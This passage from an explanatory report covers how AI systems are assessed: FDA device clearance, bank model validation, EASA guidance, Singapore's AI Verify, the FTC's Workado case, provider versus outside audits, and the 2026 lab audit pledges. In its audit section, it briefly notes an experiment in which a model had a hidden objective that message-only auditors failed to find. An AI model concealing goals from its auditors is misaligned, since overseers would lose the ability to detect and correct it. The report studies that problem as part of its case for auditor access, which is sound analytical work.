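Most AI devices, however, reach the market by an easier route. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the device is as safe and effective as the older one. This is reasonable if the older device works. But a scan reader may reach the market because it is equivalent to an earlier reader, which was itself equivalent to a still earlier one. The best evidence of benefit to patients may then be several products back, or missing.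 This would help explain why so few AI devices have a registered clinical trial.

The FDA can also approve a plan for changes in advance. If a maker wants to retrain its model every year, the plan sets out what may change, how the maker will test each new version and what result the version must reach. The maker can then release versions within the plan without a new application. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider specified in its first assessment.

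Bank supervisors in the United States have a longer tradition of checking models after people start using them. In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency divided the validation of a model into three activities:

- Evaluating conceptual soundness means asking whether the design, data and assumptions make sense for the model's use.
- Ongoing monitoring means checking that the model still works as products, customers and markets change.
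- Outcomes analysis means comparing its predictions with what happened.

The three activities catch different faults. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default and 300 do, outcomes analysis shows 100 more defaults than expected. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness could have passed the same check, because its cost predictions were fairly good. Reviewers examining its conceptual soundness would have asked why the hospital was using cost to measure need.

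Outcomes analysis has its own gap in lending, because the bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. It never learns how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. The benefits office has a milder form of this problem with unflagged letters, because it can read a sample of them.

The 2011 guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who did not build the model and have enough influence to get it changed. These people can work for the bank. The bank also remains responsible for models it buys. Supervisors can replace such guidance without a new law, so a bank should check the current text before relying on the 2011 wording, particularly for language models.

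The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies heavily on evidence of how developers build a system, because the failures that matter most in aviation are too rare to appear in any practical test. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes "learning assurance", a planned process in which the developer defines the system's operating conditions, shows that the data represent them, controls the training and verifies the finished model. The developer must also recheck the model after installing it on the aircraft's hardware, where it may behave slightly differently.

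EASA also asks for explainability, and separates it by audience. Engineers and investigators need enough information to understand the model during development and after an incident. Pilots need an explanation they can use in the time available. If a system advises a pilot to divert to another airport, "fuel below reserve in 20 minutes" is probably more useful than a ranking of 50 inputs. EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

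The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications in November 2025. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. The Act requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules, under provisions that have applied since 27 July 2026.

### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022, is a voluntary testing framework with free software. A company uses it to run technical tests on its model and to complete process checks, in which it reports what it did and what documents it has as evidence. The published framework lists 15 process checks for transparency and one for explainability. For the explainability check, the company reports whether it preferred models that either produce explanations of their decisions or can be read directly by people. Separate software can calculate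 which inputs contributed most to a model's outputs.

Transparency is easy to divide into things a company can document, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI or publishing the system's limits. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the particular model, and a company can find out only by running that model. The difference between 15 and one therefore doesn't mean that the framework treats transparency as 15 times as important.

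A process check tests whether a company has a practice in place and can show evidence of it. This helps find omissions, such as a failure to tell the benefits office that faint scans reduce accuracy. But a company could pass all 15 transparency checks with a system that misses 30 of 50 urgent letters. It could also pass the explainability check with a tool that gives the same heat map for a trained model and a random one. AI Verify does not set a minimum level of performance, and Singapore does not present a completed report as a guarantee of safety.

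Singapore has since tried testing complete applications. In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology authority paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that the risks worth testing depended on the application, so a standard list helped only to a limited extent. They seldom started with suitable test data and often had to create it. Testing only the final output could miss the cause of a failure, so some testers also examined the intermediate steps. Testers used language models to score answers, but people had to design the scoring carefully and check samples of it.

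All of this would apply to the letter system. For example, a tester who saw only the final mark could not tell whether the scanner had lost half a page or the model had misread a complete page. But the organisations volunteered and there was no comparison group, so the pilot provides practical advice about testing but doesn't show how many faults outside testers find that a company's own staff would miss.

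### An advertised accuracy of 98%

In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The FTC attributed the gap to the tool's training. Workado said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Even if the 98% figure had been accurate for student essays, it would have been poor evidence for a customer who wanted to check marketing copy.

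The FTC did not need a special law on AI because American law already prohibits deceptive advertising and requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A stated purpose, a number and a test on the right kind of text were enough, so the FTC did not need to know how the tool reached any particular answer.

Workado settled, so no court examined the 53% or how the testers had measured it. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC. This kind of enforcement is weak because it comes late, after people have paid for the tool and may have accused writers based on its answers. The FTC also had a precise claim to test, and a vague one such as "industry-leading detection" would have been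 much harder to challenge.

### Whether the provider or an outsider should check

Self-assessment is cheaper than outside assessment, mainly because an outsider has to repeat work. Labelling the 6,200 letters for a test that allows two misses would take two readers a combined 207 hours or so. A provider with 50 customers could pay an outside assessor to do this once, which works out to about four hours of labelling per customer. The result would apply only to offices with similar post, and each office would still need a smaller test of its own.

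Providers usually know more about the system than outside assessors do. Their engineers know which data they removed and which versions failed, which an assessor may take weeks to find out. But neither group knows what a missed letter does to a tenant. An experienced caseworker may judge the test labels better than a certified auditor, and an assessor can hire one for a few days.

Whether an outside audit finds anything can depend on the auditor's access. In the experiment with a hidden objective, the only team that failed to find it was limited to sending the model messages. Notified bodies have a legal right to access the data and, where necessary, the model. A private auditor sees only what its contract allows, so a report that does not state what the auditor could examine is hard to interpret.

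The main argument for outside assessors is that they are independent. A provider loses money if it fails its own system, and its staff may honestly make the same mistake twice. But an outside assessor is not fully independent if the provider chooses and pays it. Article 43 lets a biometrics provider choose any notified body, which could favour lenient ones. But when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. For certain systems from large AI companies and platforms, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires. It delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the job if the body does it badly, although the provider still pays.

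Defenders of self-assessment can point to the heavy fines providers face if an authority later finds that they broke the rules, but the strength of this argument depends on how often authorities inspect. If a national authority inspected 20 of 2,000 systems a year, a provider with a weak file would have a 1% chance of being inspected that year. Complaints would make an inspection more likely for faults that people notice, such as a stopped payment. They would do little to expose the letter system's misses, because a tenant whose letter waits two weeks will probably blame a slow office.

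Self-assessment therefore seems reasonable where buyers can cheaply repeat the test and the people harmed can see that something went wrong. Otherwise, an outsider should at least choose the test cases and count the errors, even if the provider does everything else. The office could ask for this outside check on the payment system, since the Act will not require it.

The largest American AI developers have so far promised outside audits without any law requiring them. In a September 2026 accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made four commitments without deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical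 safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary, and none of the deadlines had passed when Stan reported them on 6 December. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because no date has been set for the auditor to finish. The auditors will start up to a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due, so at first they may have to help write the criteria or use criteria from elsewhere. Outsiders can judge these audits better once the companies disclose what the auditors may examine, which claims they are checking and whether they can publish a bad result.
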